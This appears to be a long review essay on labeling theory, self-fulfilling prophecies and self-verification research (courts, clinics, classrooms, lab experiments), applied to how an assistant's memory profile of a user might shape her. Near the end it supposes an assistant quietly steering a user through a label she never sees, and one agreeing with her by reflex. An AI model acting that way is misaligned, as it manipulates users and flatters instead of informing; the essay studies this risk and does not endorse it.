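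In 1989 Bruce Link and colleagues proposed a *modified labeling theory*, which makes the smaller claim that a psychiatric label can contribute to later episodes but doesn't cause the original illness. In their account, people grow up learning that others look down on psychiatric patients, so those who become patients have reason to expect rejection and may hide the diagnosis or avoid company. As a result they lose friends, work and confidence, which leaves them more vulnerable to another episode. Expecting rejection can do this harm even if nobody rejects the patient.

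The philosopher Ian Hacking added that people can also change the labels experts give them, which he called the *looping effect*. People can react to being classified and change until the classification no longer fits, and the experts then revise it. Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, a diagnosis that patients and therapists together changed a great deal within a few decades. He also pointed out that people can react without knowing how they are classified. Schools put hyperactive children in specially calm classrooms, and the children responded to the classrooms even if they had never heard the word "hyperactive". An assistant that revises its profile of Maya as she changes is part of a similar loop, though Hacking was writing about whole categories of people and her profile describes only her.

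### Two ways for a label to work

A label can affect people by changing how they see themselves, as when a boy hears that he is a delinquent, believes it and behaves like one. It can also change how others treat them. The school may expel the boy and the police may watch him, whether or not he believes the label. The two mechanisms often combine, since a boy whom everybody treats as a delinquent has some reason to conclude that he is one.

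The two mechanisms can be told apart when only one side knows about the label. If only the boy knows, any effect must come through his self-concept, and if only his teachers know, it must start with how they treat him. An acted-on label resembles the second case. When Maya reads a trait label in her memory summary, both mechanisms are possible, because the assistant has the label too.

People usually know about their own convictions and diagnoses, and so do at least some of the people around them. This makes it hard for researchers in courts and clinics to tell the mechanisms apart. The school experiments are better for this.

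### Going to court

Labeling theory lost influence in criminology after the 1960s. *Labeling Theory* (2015), a handbook chapter, attributes this partly to a shift toward theories that focus on the individual, in reaction to the rebellion of that decade. Critics also made the serious objection that boys who get arrested have usually committed more offenses than boys who don't, and would probably commit more afterward with or without the arrest. Early studies could not easily rule this out. Many sampled only people who already had a label, or collected all their data at one point in time, as Restivo and Lanier note in *Measuring the Contextual Effects and Mitigating Factors of Labeling Theory* (2015).

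Defenders replied that the critics had tested a crude version of the theory. In 1989 Raymond Paternoster and LeeAnn Iovanni argued that researchers should expect a label to produce crime only indirectly, through a changed identity, lost opportunities or new friends. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because when a study finds no effect, the people in it may not have experienced any of these changes.

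Random assignment is a better answer to the critics, and juvenile courts have allowed it surprisingly often. In *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010) pooled 29 trials with 7,304 young people who had got into trouble. They were assigned at random, or in a few trials by alternation, either to go through the juvenile justice system or to get an alternative, which was release or a program with services such as family counseling. At the first follow-up, after 10 or 11 months on average, those who had gone through the system had done slightly worse, by 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance. At the longest follow-up, after about a year on average, the gap was 0.15, and chance is a less likely explanation. If 40% of the group given an alternative had offended again, a gap of that size would put the other group at about 47%.

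Going through the system involves more than a label, however. The gap was 0.16 in trials where the alternative was a program and 0.04 where it was plain release, and neither gap is distinguishable from zero on its own. Plain release is the fairer comparison for labeling theory, because a counseling program may itself do some good. Researchers at Michigan State University, who had helped develop one such program, ran 12 of the trials. The gap was 0.20 in those trials and 0.03 in the rest. So these trials are only weak evidence that the label itself does harm.

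The trials may also understate a label's total effect. In many of them, the young people had already had contact with the police before random assignment, so both groups were already labeled to some degree, and the trials compared more labeling with less.

Petrosino and colleagues mention labeling as a possible explanation but could not isolate its effect. Another possible explanation is that police watch people who have been through the system more closely, and so catch them more often. In the five trials that asked the young people about their offenses, those who had gone through the system reported more, by 0.15 standard deviations. This is only weak evidence against the policing explanation, because the difference could also be due to chance.

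The trials also cannot separate shift, in which the experience pushes otherwise law-abiding teenagers toward crime, from entrenchment, in which it keeps teenagers offending when they were about to stop. Most teenagers who break the law grow out of it, so a higher rate of reoffending in the processed group could reflect either effect or both.

In the three trials restricted to first offenders, going through the system appeared to *reduce* later offending by 0.31 standard deviations, while in the eight trials where most participants had a record, it increased offending by 0.29. This fits labeling theory poorly, since a label should presumably matter most to someone who has never had it before. However, the result for first offenders could be due to chance, because it comes from only three trials.

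### Conviction without the word "felon"

When Florida judges sentence someone to probation for a felony, they can withhold the formal conviction, which nearly separates the label from the punishment. The person still serves probation but can lawfully say they aren't a convicted felon. Judges did this in about half of such cases, according to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*. Ted Chiricos, William Bales and colleagues (2007) compared 95,919 people with and without the formal label. Those with the label were significantly more likely to reoffend within two years, and the difference was larger among women, white people, and people who had reached 30 without a conviction.

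This study is much larger than all the juvenile trials combined, but judges chose whom to spare the label, and they presumably chose people who seemed likely to stay out of trouble. Bontrager, Bales and Chiricos (2005), in *Race, Ethnicity, Threat and the Labeling of Convicted Felons*, studied these decisions for 91,477 men and found that judges were less likely to withhold the label from Black and Hispanic men, other things being equal. Researchers can adjust for race and criminal history, which court files record, but not for a judge's hunch about a defendant. If those hunches are better than chance, the label will look more harmful than it is.

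Withholding the conviction also preserves someone's civil rights and makes it easier for them to find work. A person who loses a job over a conviction may turn to crime without ever coming to think of themselves as a felon. The Florida result is therefore decent evidence that labels limit people's opportunities, but it leaves open whether they change self-concepts. In a related dissertation, *Being Labeled a Felon and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, Barrick (2007) found that the felony label did more damage to inexperienced offenders than to experienced ones. Lost opportunities might also explain why the Florida result and the juvenile trials disagree about first offenders, since an adult with a clean record often has a career to lose and a 14-year-old doesn't.

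### Measuring the self-concept directly

Restivo and Lanier tried to estimate how much of a label's effect comes from changes in self-concept. They used interviews with 677 American children from high-risk backgrounds, who were about 12 at the first interview, 14 at the second and 15 at the third. At the second interview, 23% reported an arrest in the previous two years. Arrest predicted delinquency at the third interview (standardized coefficient 0.19), after adjustment for earlier delinquency and several background factors.

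The researchers then added possible intermediate causes to the model. If arrest leads to delinquency through one of them, adding it should shrink the coefficient for arrest.

| Added to the model | Coefficient for arrest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 |
| Negative self-concept | 0.18 |
| Expectations about school and work | 0.16 |
| Delinquent friends | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.09 |

Self-concept made almost no difference. The reason is easier to see by splitting the path into two steps. The part of the effect that passes through a variable is roughly

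$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b,$$

where $a$ is the effect of arrest on that variable and $b$ is the effect of the variable on delinquency. For delinquent friends this comes to 0.17 × 0.46, or about 0.08. For self-concept it is 0.05 × 0.15, which is less than 0.01. Children with a poor opinion of themselves did commit somewhat more offenses, but an arrest hardly lowered a child's opinion of themselves in the first place. (Restivo and Lanier mark the 0.05 as statistically significant, but the unstandardized estimate is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, which normally wouldn't qualify.)

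That is weak evidence against the idea that labels work through the self-concept, because the study measured self-esteem. The children answered ten questions about whether they had good qualities or generally felt like a failure, and a boy can have high self-esteem and be proud of his reputation as a delinquent. Restivo and Lanier acknowledge that a measure of *deviant* self-concept would have been more useful, but their data didn't include one. They also measured self-concept and delinquency in the same interview, so the offending could have affected the self-concept.

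Ross Matsueda (1992) used a more suitable measure. In an American survey, teenagers reported whether their parents, friends and teachers saw them as rule-breakers. Those who believed they were seen this way later offended more, and their parents' actual opinions seemed to affect offending largely through this belief. The belief partly reflected what the teenagers had already done, so others had not simply imposed it on them. Even so, Matsueda's result suggests that researchers should ask about the particular trait in the label. They should ask Maya whether she finishes things, because a general question about how she feels about herself could miss the change.

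People also differ in how readily they accept a label. *Reconsidering Labels and Primary Deviance* describes earlier research proposing that girls are less likely than boys to make a delinquent label part of their self-concept, because delinquency fits conventional ideas of masculinity better than those of femininity. If that is right, people accept a label more readily when it fits what they already believe.

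### Psychiatric patients

Walter Gove, the best-known critic of labeling theory in psychiatry, argued that people become patients because they are seriously ill, and that their illness explains most of their later troubles. He thought the stigma was usually mild and short-lived, and that treatment did more good than the label did harm. Researchers can hardly assign diagnoses at random to settle this, so Link used another kind of comparison.

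Link asked psychiatric patients and other residents of the same part of New York how much they thought most people would look down on former patients or refuse to hire them. Both groups tended to expect that former patients would be rejected. This expectation made little difference to the lives of people who had never had treatment. But patients who expected more rejection were more demoralized and more likely to be out of work, and the 1989 study found that they had less support from people outside their households.

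If the pattern arose only because gloomy people expect the worst of everyone and also fare worse, it should have appeared in the untreated group, who had no psychiatric label, but it didn't. Among patients, though, rejection could still cause the expectation rather than result from it, since someone who has lost a job because of a diagnosis will naturally expect more rejection. Link also measured mainly patients' beliefs about *other people*. A patient who thinks neighbors will shun her may stay at home without changing how she sees herself.

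In a related experiment, Link, Cullen and colleagues described a person to members of the public and varied whether that person had been hospitalized for mental illness. Earlier researchers had often found that such a label made little difference to how much contact people would accept. Link and colleagues also asked participants how dangerous they thought mental patients were. The label increased the distance wanted by participants who thought patients were dangerous, while those who saw no threat wanted little distance from a labeled person. When the two groups were averaged together, their reactions largely canceled out. A study of assistant memory could miss an effect in the same way if it averaged over people who trust the assistant and people who don't.

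### What teachers expect

A teacher's private expectation of a pupil comes closest in this research to a label that someone acts on. The pupil doesn't hear the expectation, so it can affect the pupil only through what the teacher does, such as setting harder work or being more patient with wrong answers.

For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Rosenthal and Jacobson gave the children at an American elementary school an IQ test under an impressive false name. They then chose about a fifth of the children at random and told the teachers that the test had identified these children as about to spurt ahead. By the end of the experiment, the 65 chosen children had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points, and the other 255 had gained 8.4.

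Almost all of the difference came from the 19 special children in the first two grades. The special first graders gained 15.4 points more than their classmates and the special second graders 9.5 more, while in the four higher grades the difference ranged from about −1 to +3. Some of the scores are also hard to believe. In *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2007) lists five special children whose scores included rises from 17 to 110 and from 133 to 202, and notes that the overall difference disappears without those five. Rosenthal and Jacobson themselves report in a footnote that Rosenthal and Judy Evans repeated the experiment in two Midwestern schools and found no advantage in total IQ.

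Other researchers then tried the experiment, with mixed success. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, found much of the reason. Across 18 experiments, the average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it depended heavily on how long the teachers had known their pupils before the researchers misled them. The table's last column converts the effects to IQ points, taking a standard deviation as 15 points.

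| Weeks teachers had known their pupils | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

Teachers who had spent a few weeks with a child mostly ignored what the researchers told them. In one of the failed experiments, 61% of the teachers said afterward that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement. The effect reappeared in seventh grade, when many American pupils move to a new school where nobody knows them. Acquaintance may not explain everything, because the researchers who approached teachers early also tended to carry out the deception more carefully. Still, time spent with the pupils accounted for more than half of the variation among the experiments, an unusually clear result for this field.

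Outside experiments, nobody plants false expectations, and teachers are mostly right about their pupils. Jussim reports that in ordinary classrooms, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and pupils' later achievement reflects accuracy, and the rest is self-fulfilling prophecy. Teachers' expectations also predict grades better than they predict standardized test scores, probably because teachers award the grades themselves. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it read Maya's next half-finished plan as further proof that she gives up. Her profile would then seem better supported even though she hadn't changed.

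Jussim calls the effects of teacher expectations "small, fragile and fleeting". His review with Kent Harber, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), reached a similar conclusion, finding that the effects are more likely to fade than to build up over the years. But some of the largest effects on record are among Black pupils, poorer pupils and pupils with a history of low achievement. Diagnostic labels such as ADHD can also powerfully shape what teachers expect, presumably because they seem scientific. Rigid teachers produce larger effects than flexible ones, who correct a wrong expectation before it has much influence. Contrary to what many early researchers suspected, high expectations seem to help pupils more than low ones hurt them.

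### When the same teacher stays

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) examines the question of fading using school records from North Carolina. Teachers rated each pupil's mastery of math and reading on a four-level scale, just after the state tests but before seeing the scores. Ratings follow ability, so to isolate the effect of expectations, Hill and Jones estimated each teacher's general optimism from other years' pupils, then compared the same child's scores under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised test scores by 0.067 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. As a check, they confirmed that next year's teacher had essentially no effect on this year's score.

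The benefit had gone by the following year, except among the few pupils, roughly 3% in any year, who had the same teacher twice. For them, the expectation from the first year had about double the usual effect on scores in the second, though the estimate is less precise. Hill and Jones suggest that an expectation recorded a year earlier is less accurate and therefore leaves more room for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that these pupils still had an optimistic teacher. Either way, the effect seems to last while the person who holds the expectation is around, and a user can keep the same assistant with memory for years.

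These studies mostly concern teachers who expect more or less of a child than they otherwise would. In 1983 Harris Cooper and Thomas Good described a subtler problem called *sustaining expectation effects*. A teacher expects a pupil to carry on as before and so misses signs that the pupil is ready for something harder. The expectation was correct when it formed, and the harm comes from keeping it too long. This closely resembles entrenchment through an acted-on label. The classic experiments can't detect it, because the researchers introduce a new expectation and then look for a change.

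### A photograph and a telephone call

In 1977 Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid tested whether believing something about a person could make that person act accordingly within minutes. They had pairs of students, a man and a woman who had never met, talk by telephone for about ten minutes. Beforehand, each man saw a photograph supposedly of his partner. It actually showed another woman, whom other students had rated attractive or unattractive. The women knew nothing about the photographs. Judges who heard recordings of only the women's side of the calls rated the women friendlier and more sociable when the man had believed he was talking to someone attractive. The men in that group had been warmer themselves, which is probably how their belief affected the women.

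The conditions were ideal for such an effect because the men knew almost nothing else about the women. Jussim (2007) points out in *Self Fulfilling Prophecies* that people readily abandon a stereotype once they have clear and relevant information about an individual. The experiment was also designed to study behavior during one phone call, not whether the women thought of themselves as any friendlier afterward.

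In a 1978 experiment, Snyder and William Swann used a competitive game to study what might make such a change last. They told some players that their opponent was a hostile person. Those players behaved more aggressively, and their opponents became more aggressive in return. The opponents then played someone new, who had heard nothing about them. They stayed hostile only if the researchers had led them to see their earlier play as reflecting their own personality.

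The same condition could decide whether an acted-on label changes Maya's self-concept. Suppose the assistant keeps recommending short courses and she keeps taking them. If she knows why it recommends them, she can attribute her choices to the assistant. If the recommendations look like neutral advice, she will probably conclude that she prefers short courses or can't manage long ones. An acted-on label may therefore be more likely to affect her self-concept if she doesn't know about it. Nobody has tested this with an assistant.

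### From official labels to a memory profile

The clearest harm in the court studies probably applies least to AI memory. A felony conviction can come up in every job interview, but no college or employer will reject Maya because of a line in her ChatGPT memory. She also has little reason to hide from people because of it, so the fear of rejection that Link studied mostly doesn't apply either. This could change if companies began to share profiles with others. Google's import tool moves profiles between assistants, but only when the user pastes one in.

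Official labels also carry the authority of a judge or a doctor. A profile lacks that authority, but it may still seem credible because it draws on hundreds of the user's own conversations. Maya can also correct or delete at least the parts of her profile that the product shows her, which a teenager can't do with a court record.

That leaves the way the assistant treats Maya, and the teacher studies are the best guide to it. Even after two years of chats with her, the model starts each new one with little more than a summary of the old ones. In that respect it is more like the teachers in Raudenbush's top row, who had a researcher's prediction and no experience of their own to set against it, than like a teacher who has known a pupil for months and can't be misled about her.

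The comparison is too harsh in one way, because researchers chose the "special" pupils at random, while a profile is based on what the user said and will often be roughly right. A self-fulfilling prophecy by definition begins with a false belief, so an accurate label can't produce one. The danger comes from labels that are wrong, which is likely when users mostly bring an assistant their problems, and from labels that were once accurate but haven't been updated. A system that revises its entries as new evidence comes in would be more like Jussim's flexible teachers, provided it can detect when the evidence has changed.

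As for size, the typical effects in schools are between about 0.07 and 0.2 standard deviations. That is a sensible starting guess for how much an acted-on label might change what people do, and the effect on their self-concept could well be smaller, since it would come later and depend on how they explained their own behavior. If ratings on Maya's seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1, an effect of 0.1 would move her by a tenth of a point, far too little to notice in one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, a study that compares two groups needs roughly

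$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. For $d = 0.1$ that is 1,600 people with memory and 1,600 without, and for the North Carolina effect of 0.067 it is about 3,600 in each group. The 38 students in the study by Jain and colleagues would have been far too few.

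## Experiments that tell people what they are like

Courts, clinics and schools attach consequences to their labels, which makes it hard to know what the labels do by themselves. Psychologists can remove the consequences by telling randomly chosen people that they are tidy, charitable or submissive, then watching how those people behave or asking them to rate themselves. These experiments are the most direct evidence on stated labels. But many ended within a day, and several recorded only what people did, without asking what they believed about themselves.

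### Two theories with opposite predictions

According to Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, people learn about themselves much as they learn about others. *Self-Perception Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that they infer their attitudes, beliefs and other inner states from their own behavior. Bem added that they do this mainly when they have little other evidence. Maya, for example, may have no firm sense of whether she is persistent. If somebody asks, she may remember that she recently dropped two courses and conclude, as a stranger would, that she is not.

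Bem's theory is about behavior, but it extends easily to other people's remarks. When someone labels Maya, she learns how an observer interprets what she did and is reminded of things she might not have thought about. On this view, labels should change how people see themselves fairly easily, especially where they had no strong opinion.

William Swann's *self-verification theory* starts from a similar idea, that children form a view of themselves by watching their own behavior and other people's reactions to it. But once they have such a view, Swann argues in *Identity Negotiation* (1987), they protect it. One reason is that they use it to predict what will happen to them. Someone who knows she lacks an ability, for example, can avoid situations in which she would fail. Another is that friends and colleagues expect them to stay roughly the same. Both reasons also apply to unflattering views,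 so the theory predicts that people will resist labels that don't fit their view of themselves and welcome labels that do, even unpleasant ones.

Suppose Maya thinks she is reliable and reads that she "struggles to finish what she starts". Bem's theory suggests that she may lower her opinion of herself, and Swann's suggests that she will dispute the description. If she already thinks of herself as a quitter, Bem's theory suggests that her opinion will change little, while Swann's predicts that she will find the description unusually convincing.

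*Self-enhancement* theory, a rival to Swann's, holds that people want to think well of themselves. It predicts that everyone will accept praise and reject criticism, whatever they already believe about themselves. The two theories make the same prediction for people with a high opinion of themselves, so testing one against the other requires studying people with a low opinion of themselves.

### Tidy pupils and charitable donors

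Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to stop fifth graders from littering. Adults repeatedly told one group of pupils that they were neat and tidy people and another group that they *should* be. A control group heard neither message. The pupils who were called tidy improved the most. They were still tidier two weeks later, when the pupils who were told they should be tidy were doing no better than the control group.

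In a second experiment, adults told second graders that they were good at math, or that they worked hard at it. This helped the children more than urging them to be good at math or to work hard, though rewarding them for solving problems also worked well. The effect was again more than momentary, since the last tests took place several weeks after the first, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*.

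Miller and colleagues suggest that urging often fails because it implies that the child is currently untidy, while a label hides the attempt to persuade. A line in a memory summary doesn't look like persuasion either. But the littering experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because each treatment went to a whole class. The experiment really compares three classes, and one unusually strict teacher could account for a good part of the difference.

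Kraut (1973) tested flattering and unflattering labels on individuals in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*. A woman collecting for the Heart Association went door to door in New Haven, Connecticut. She told a random half of the people who gave money that they were generous and that she wished more people were as charitable. She told half of those who refused that they were uncharitable, and left them a card reading "Uncharitable people give excuses and refuse to help others. Are you one?" One to two weeks later, a man who didn't know who had received which label came to collect for multiple sclerosis research and care. He reached 153 of the original 205 people.

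| Response to the first collector | Average second gift with label | Average second gift without label |
|---|---|---|
| Gave money | $0.70 | $0.41 |
| Refused | $0.23 | $0.33 |

Among people who had given the first time, 62% of those with the label gave again, compared with 47% of those without it, a gap equivalent to roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Among those who had refused, the difference between people with and without the label could be chance. The unflattering label may have been too unpleasant to accept, or the gifts may already have been too small to fall much further.

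Even the first result is fragile. Kraut used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance. The second collector also failed to reach 38% of the people with the charitable label, compared with about 18% of everyone else. Judging from Kraut's figures, about 60 people received that label, the collector reached 37 of them, and 23 gave. At the other groups' dropout rate, the collector would have reached about 50. If none of the 13 extra people had given, the rate would have been 46% (23 of 50) and the effect would have disappeared. That is the worst case, but perhaps people who had just been praised for giving were avoiding the next collector.

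Kraut also doubted that the label had simply told people something new about themselves. Among people who received no label, the first donation barely predicted the second. He proposed that people don't usually draw conclusions about their character from such small acts, and that a label makes them notice the act and draw one. Maya might never have connected her two dropped courses if she hadn't seen them mentioned together.

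Burger and Caldwell (2003) measured self-concept in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, and found a change that neither Kraut nor the littering experiment shows. They asked people to sign a petition about homelessness, told some of the signers that they were helpful, and paid others a dollar. Two days later they asked everyone to help with a food drive. The signers they had called helpful saw themselves as more altruistic and agreed more often. Payment had the opposite effect on both, presumably because the dollar gave people another explanation for having signed. This is good support for Bem, and it shows each step from label to self-concept to behavior, though only over two days and for a pleasant label that followed a pleasant act.

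### False results from a genetic test

In *Learning One's Genetic Risk Changes Physiology Independent of Actual Genetic Risk*, Turnwald and colleagues (2019) tested people's genes and then told them, at random, that they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene connected with obesity. In one experiment, 116 people ran on a treadmill before and after getting their assigned result. Those who were told that their genes limited the benefit they got from exercise had less endurance the second time, and their breathing was less efficient. In the other experiment, 107 people drank the same meal before and after getting their result. Those who were told that they had a gene that makes people feel full easily felt fuller afterward and produced about two and a half times as much of a hormone that signals fullness. For some of the measures, what people were told had a larger effect than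 the gene they actually had.

The researchers corrected these labels at the end of the second session, so the experiments can't show how long the effect would have lasted, and there seems to be no direct replication. The labels also described bodies, but Lebowitz and Ahn (2017) found something similar with a label closer to character. In two online experiments, with 288 and 599 participants, they gave American adults a sham genetic test and told some of them that they were predisposed to depression. Those people then generally reported more symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. The label could not have changed how they had felt earlier, so it must have changed how they remembered or described those weeks.

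After reading that she struggles to finish things, Maya may search her memory for things she didn't finish, find several, and treat them as independent confirmation.

### Arguing back

The experiments described so far gave people no real opportunity to dispute the label. Swann and Hill thought this might explain why psychologists could easily change how people rated themselves in the laboratory, while therapists often failed after months of trying. In their 1982 experiment, people who considered themselves dominant or submissive played a game with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. During a break, the partner remarked that the participant seemed dominant or submissive. Only some participants could then go on interacting with the partner.

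People resisted descriptions that didn't match how they saw themselves. Those who thought of themselves as dominant acted especially dominant after being called submissive, and those who thought of themselves as submissive acted especially submissive after being called dominant. Participants who had the chance to resist in this way hardly changed their self-ratings afterward, while the self-ratings of those who didn't have that chance shifted toward the label.

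This explanation has not held up well. Kaufman (1989), in *Toward a Resolution of Self-Enhancement and Self-Consistency Processes*, repeated much of the procedure with 80 women, all of whom had a minute to reply. Their self-ratings still moved slightly toward the label. Kaufman had also shown them a fake letter from Princeton University, which told half of the women that dominant people are more successful and the other half that submissive people are. The women tended to resist a label if the letter had made it sound undesirable, whether or not it fitted their view of themselves, although this result was statistically weak. The experiment had no group that couldn't reply, so it can't show whether replying reduced the change, but it does show that a chance to reply doesn't always prevent it.

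Kaufman also made an important change to the game. In the original, the players were about to decide who would lead the next round, so a submissive person whose partner had just called her dominant had a practical reason to protest. She might have had to take charge. Kaufman removed that decision, and the resistance that Swann and Hill had reported didn't reappear. Some of the original resistance may therefore have come from not wanting to lead, rather than from wanting to protect a self-concept.

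Swann also describes a 1984 experiment with Robin Ely on how sure people are of themselves. Interviewers received a false description of the person they were about to meet, for example that an extravert was an introvert, and asked leading questions that fitted it. People who were unsure whether they were extraverted tended to give the answers the interviewer expected if the interviewer was confident. People who were sure resisted, and the interviewers eventually changed their minds.

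This experiment is unusually close to an acted-on label because the participants encountered the description through the questions it produced, much as Maya might encounter hers through an assistant that asks which short course she'd prefer. But the evidence is thin. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) combined the research on self-verification and left this experiment out because it didn't report enough data to calculate an effect. Of the experiments on how people behave toward someone who gives them feedback, only Swann and Hill's met the criteria for inclusion. It contributed 24 people and a correlation of 0.47, and Kwang and Swann caution against drawing conclusions from it.

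### Do people look for feedback that fits?

Swann's theory also predicts that people will seek confirmation of how they see themselves, and in 1981 Swann and Stephen Read reported several experiments in which they did. People who thought of themselves as likable spent longer reading a stranger's comments about them if they expected praise, and those who thought of themselves as dislikable spent longer if they expected criticism. In other experiments, participants chose which questions about themselves to have answered. Assertive people tended to pick questions about why they seemed assertive, and some participants spent their own money to get confirming answers. The effects were modest. Kwang and Swann put the correlation at 0.28 for reading time (64 people), and at 0.24 (79 people) and 0.20 (120 people) for two of the experiments on choosing feedback.

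Kaufman pointed out that time spent reading is an ambiguous measure, since someone might study a criticism closely to find something wrong with it. Kaufman's own first experiment shows that people can be interested in feedback without believing it. Thirty women received likability scores of 59, 68, 84 and 93 from four imaginary judges and chose one judge to meet. Twenty-one chose the judge who had given them 59. They rated that score the least accurate of the four and mostly explained their choice as curiosity.

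Recent experiments support the same conclusion. In *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception* (2025), 58 Israeli students rated their own traits, filled in questionnaires about them a week later, and received false results. Each student then gave up part of a small cash bonus to influence which questionnaires they would take again. On average, they paid to retake questionnaires whose results had contradicted their self-ratings and to avoid those whose results had matched. The effect was fairly large, at 0.77 standard deviations, and it appeared again with 59 other students and a wider range of traits.

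This contradicts Swann and Read on what feedback people look for, but agrees with Swann on what feedback they believe. The students rated the confirming results at about 79 to 90 out of 100 for accuracy, depending on how flattering they were, and the contradicting ones at 31 to 46. They may have wanted to retake a questionnaire because they thought its results were wrong. The researchers tried to rule this out by letting students choose between seeing an algorithm's score and their own earlier rating, and nearly all chose the algorithm's score. But the students already knew how they had rated themselves, so they had little reason to choose their own rating.

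Kwang and Swann's meta-analysis is the best overall comparison of self-verification and self-enhancement. In their analysis, self-verification means that people with a low opinion of themselves favor praise less strongly than people with a high opinion of themselves do, not that they prefer criticism. The numbers below are average correlations, where 0 means no effect.

| Reaction to feedback | Studies | Self-verification | Self-enhancement |
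|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, such as whether it is accurate | 38 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Feelings | 25 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Which feedback people choose | 19 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

People seem to enjoy praise whether or not they believe it. Swann proposed one of the two theories being tested, and the two researchers' decisions about which studies to exclude raised the figure for beliefs from 0.25 to 0.30. They also report extremely precise estimates of the differences between the last two columns, apparently because they mistakenly divided the variation among studies by the number of participants instead of the number of studies. With that corrected, their figures put the difference at about 1.5 standard errors for beliefs, 3 for feelings and 0.5 for choices, so only the result for feelings is clearly more than chance. Self-verification therefore looks real, but it isn't clearly the stronger motive even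 for beliefs.

People also have goals besides keeping or improving their opinion of themselves. *In Search of Information That Confirms a Desired Self-Perception* describes an experiment that led participants to believe that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed, then gave them false feedback about both. Participants more accurately remembered feedback about the trait they believed was useful. So someone who wants to become more disciplined may remember the one encouraging line in a profile and forget the rest.

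### Agreeing with a description that fits everybody

Asking users whether a memory profile is right is a poor way to check it, because people can accept a generic description as an accurate account of themselves. Bertram Forer showed this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them what looked like an individual result. Every student received the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, including one that they had a great need for other people to like and admire them. The students rated how well the description captured their personality from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3.

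Psychologists have repeated this finding many times, and it is among the most dependable in this section. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the research and concluded that people accept such descriptions more readily if they are favorable and if people believe they are specifically about them. A profile that an assistant builds from someone's own chats meets the second condition.

Jain and colleagues' students mostly said that a model's paragraph about their personality was somewhat or very accurate. Forer's students also gave high accuracy ratings to a generic description taken largely from an astrology book, so such ratings don't show that a paragraph fits one student better than another. To test that, the researchers could have shown each student their own paragraph among four written about other students and asked which was theirs. Students who guessed would be right 20% of the time.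 Even a correct choice wouldn't prove that a trait label was true, because a student could recognize the paragraph from a detail like a hobby.

Agreement doesn't show that a label has changed anyone, either. People can agree with a vague sentence because it matches what they already believed. "Struggles to finish what she starts" is a little vague, since most people have left a book unfinished. That makes it easy for Maya to accept, and she can then take it to mean something more serious.

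### Taking a label back

A user can often correct or delete a false line in a profile, but a belief the user has formed from it may be harder to remove. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only 10. Then they explained that the scores were false and had been chosen before each student began. The students still rated their ability in line with the false scores. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, made the same mistake about them.

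One explanation is that people look for reasons for their score while they still believe it. A student with a low score may decide that she has never been good at judging people and remember occasions that seem to prove it. She still remembers those occasions after the researcher withdraws the score.

Ross and colleagues mostly removed the false beliefs by telling students about this process as well as about the false score. In a 2007 replication, McFarland, Cheam and Buehler found that beliefs persisted after the standard explanation, but that also telling students the test itself was fake worked as well as explaining the process. The original students may have thought that a real test existed and that they would have done about as well on it. So the effect is real but easier to undo than it first appeared. These studies also measured beliefs about an unfamiliar skill shortly after the correction,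 and a belief about one's character could be more or less persistent.

So if Maya deletes the line about finishing things, she may still believe it for a while. Seeing that the line came from two remarks in March would probably help, because she could then judge how little evidence there was for it.

### When labels take hold

The most important condition for a label to change how someone sees themselves is probably that they are unsure whether it fits them. Both theories predict this, and Swann and Ely's interview experiment supports it. How unsure an assistant's users are depends on the person and the trait. But people often consult an assistant when making a decision, such as whether to enroll in a long course, that can make them wonder what they are capable of.

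Labels should also have more effect when they come from a credible source. Turnwald and colleagues' participants believed they were hearing about their own DNA, and even an interviewer's confidence seemed to matter. An assistant may seem credible because it tends to write confidently and its profile of a user can draw on years of chats. Separate experiments have tested how people respond to labels that come from software.

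The label must also be plausible. Kraut's canvasser described something the person had done a moment earlier, which is harder to dismiss than a remark with no evidence behind it. Most memory entries have this advantage because they start from something the user said, but an overstated entry may lose it. Swann describes experiments he ran with Pelham and Chidester in which people who were sure of their views about sex roles were asked questions that implied more extreme versions of those views. They objected and ended up with more moderate views than before. The entry "never finishes anything" might similarly prompt Maya to list the things she has finished.

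Being able to reply probably protects people less than Swann and Hill believed, but an assistant's users have more opportunity to reply than most participants in these experiments did. Maya can tell ChatGPT that it is wrong about her, and it will probably agree, since assistants tend to be agreeable. But she can't contradict a label that she never sees, as when the assistant merely recommends shorter courses because of it.

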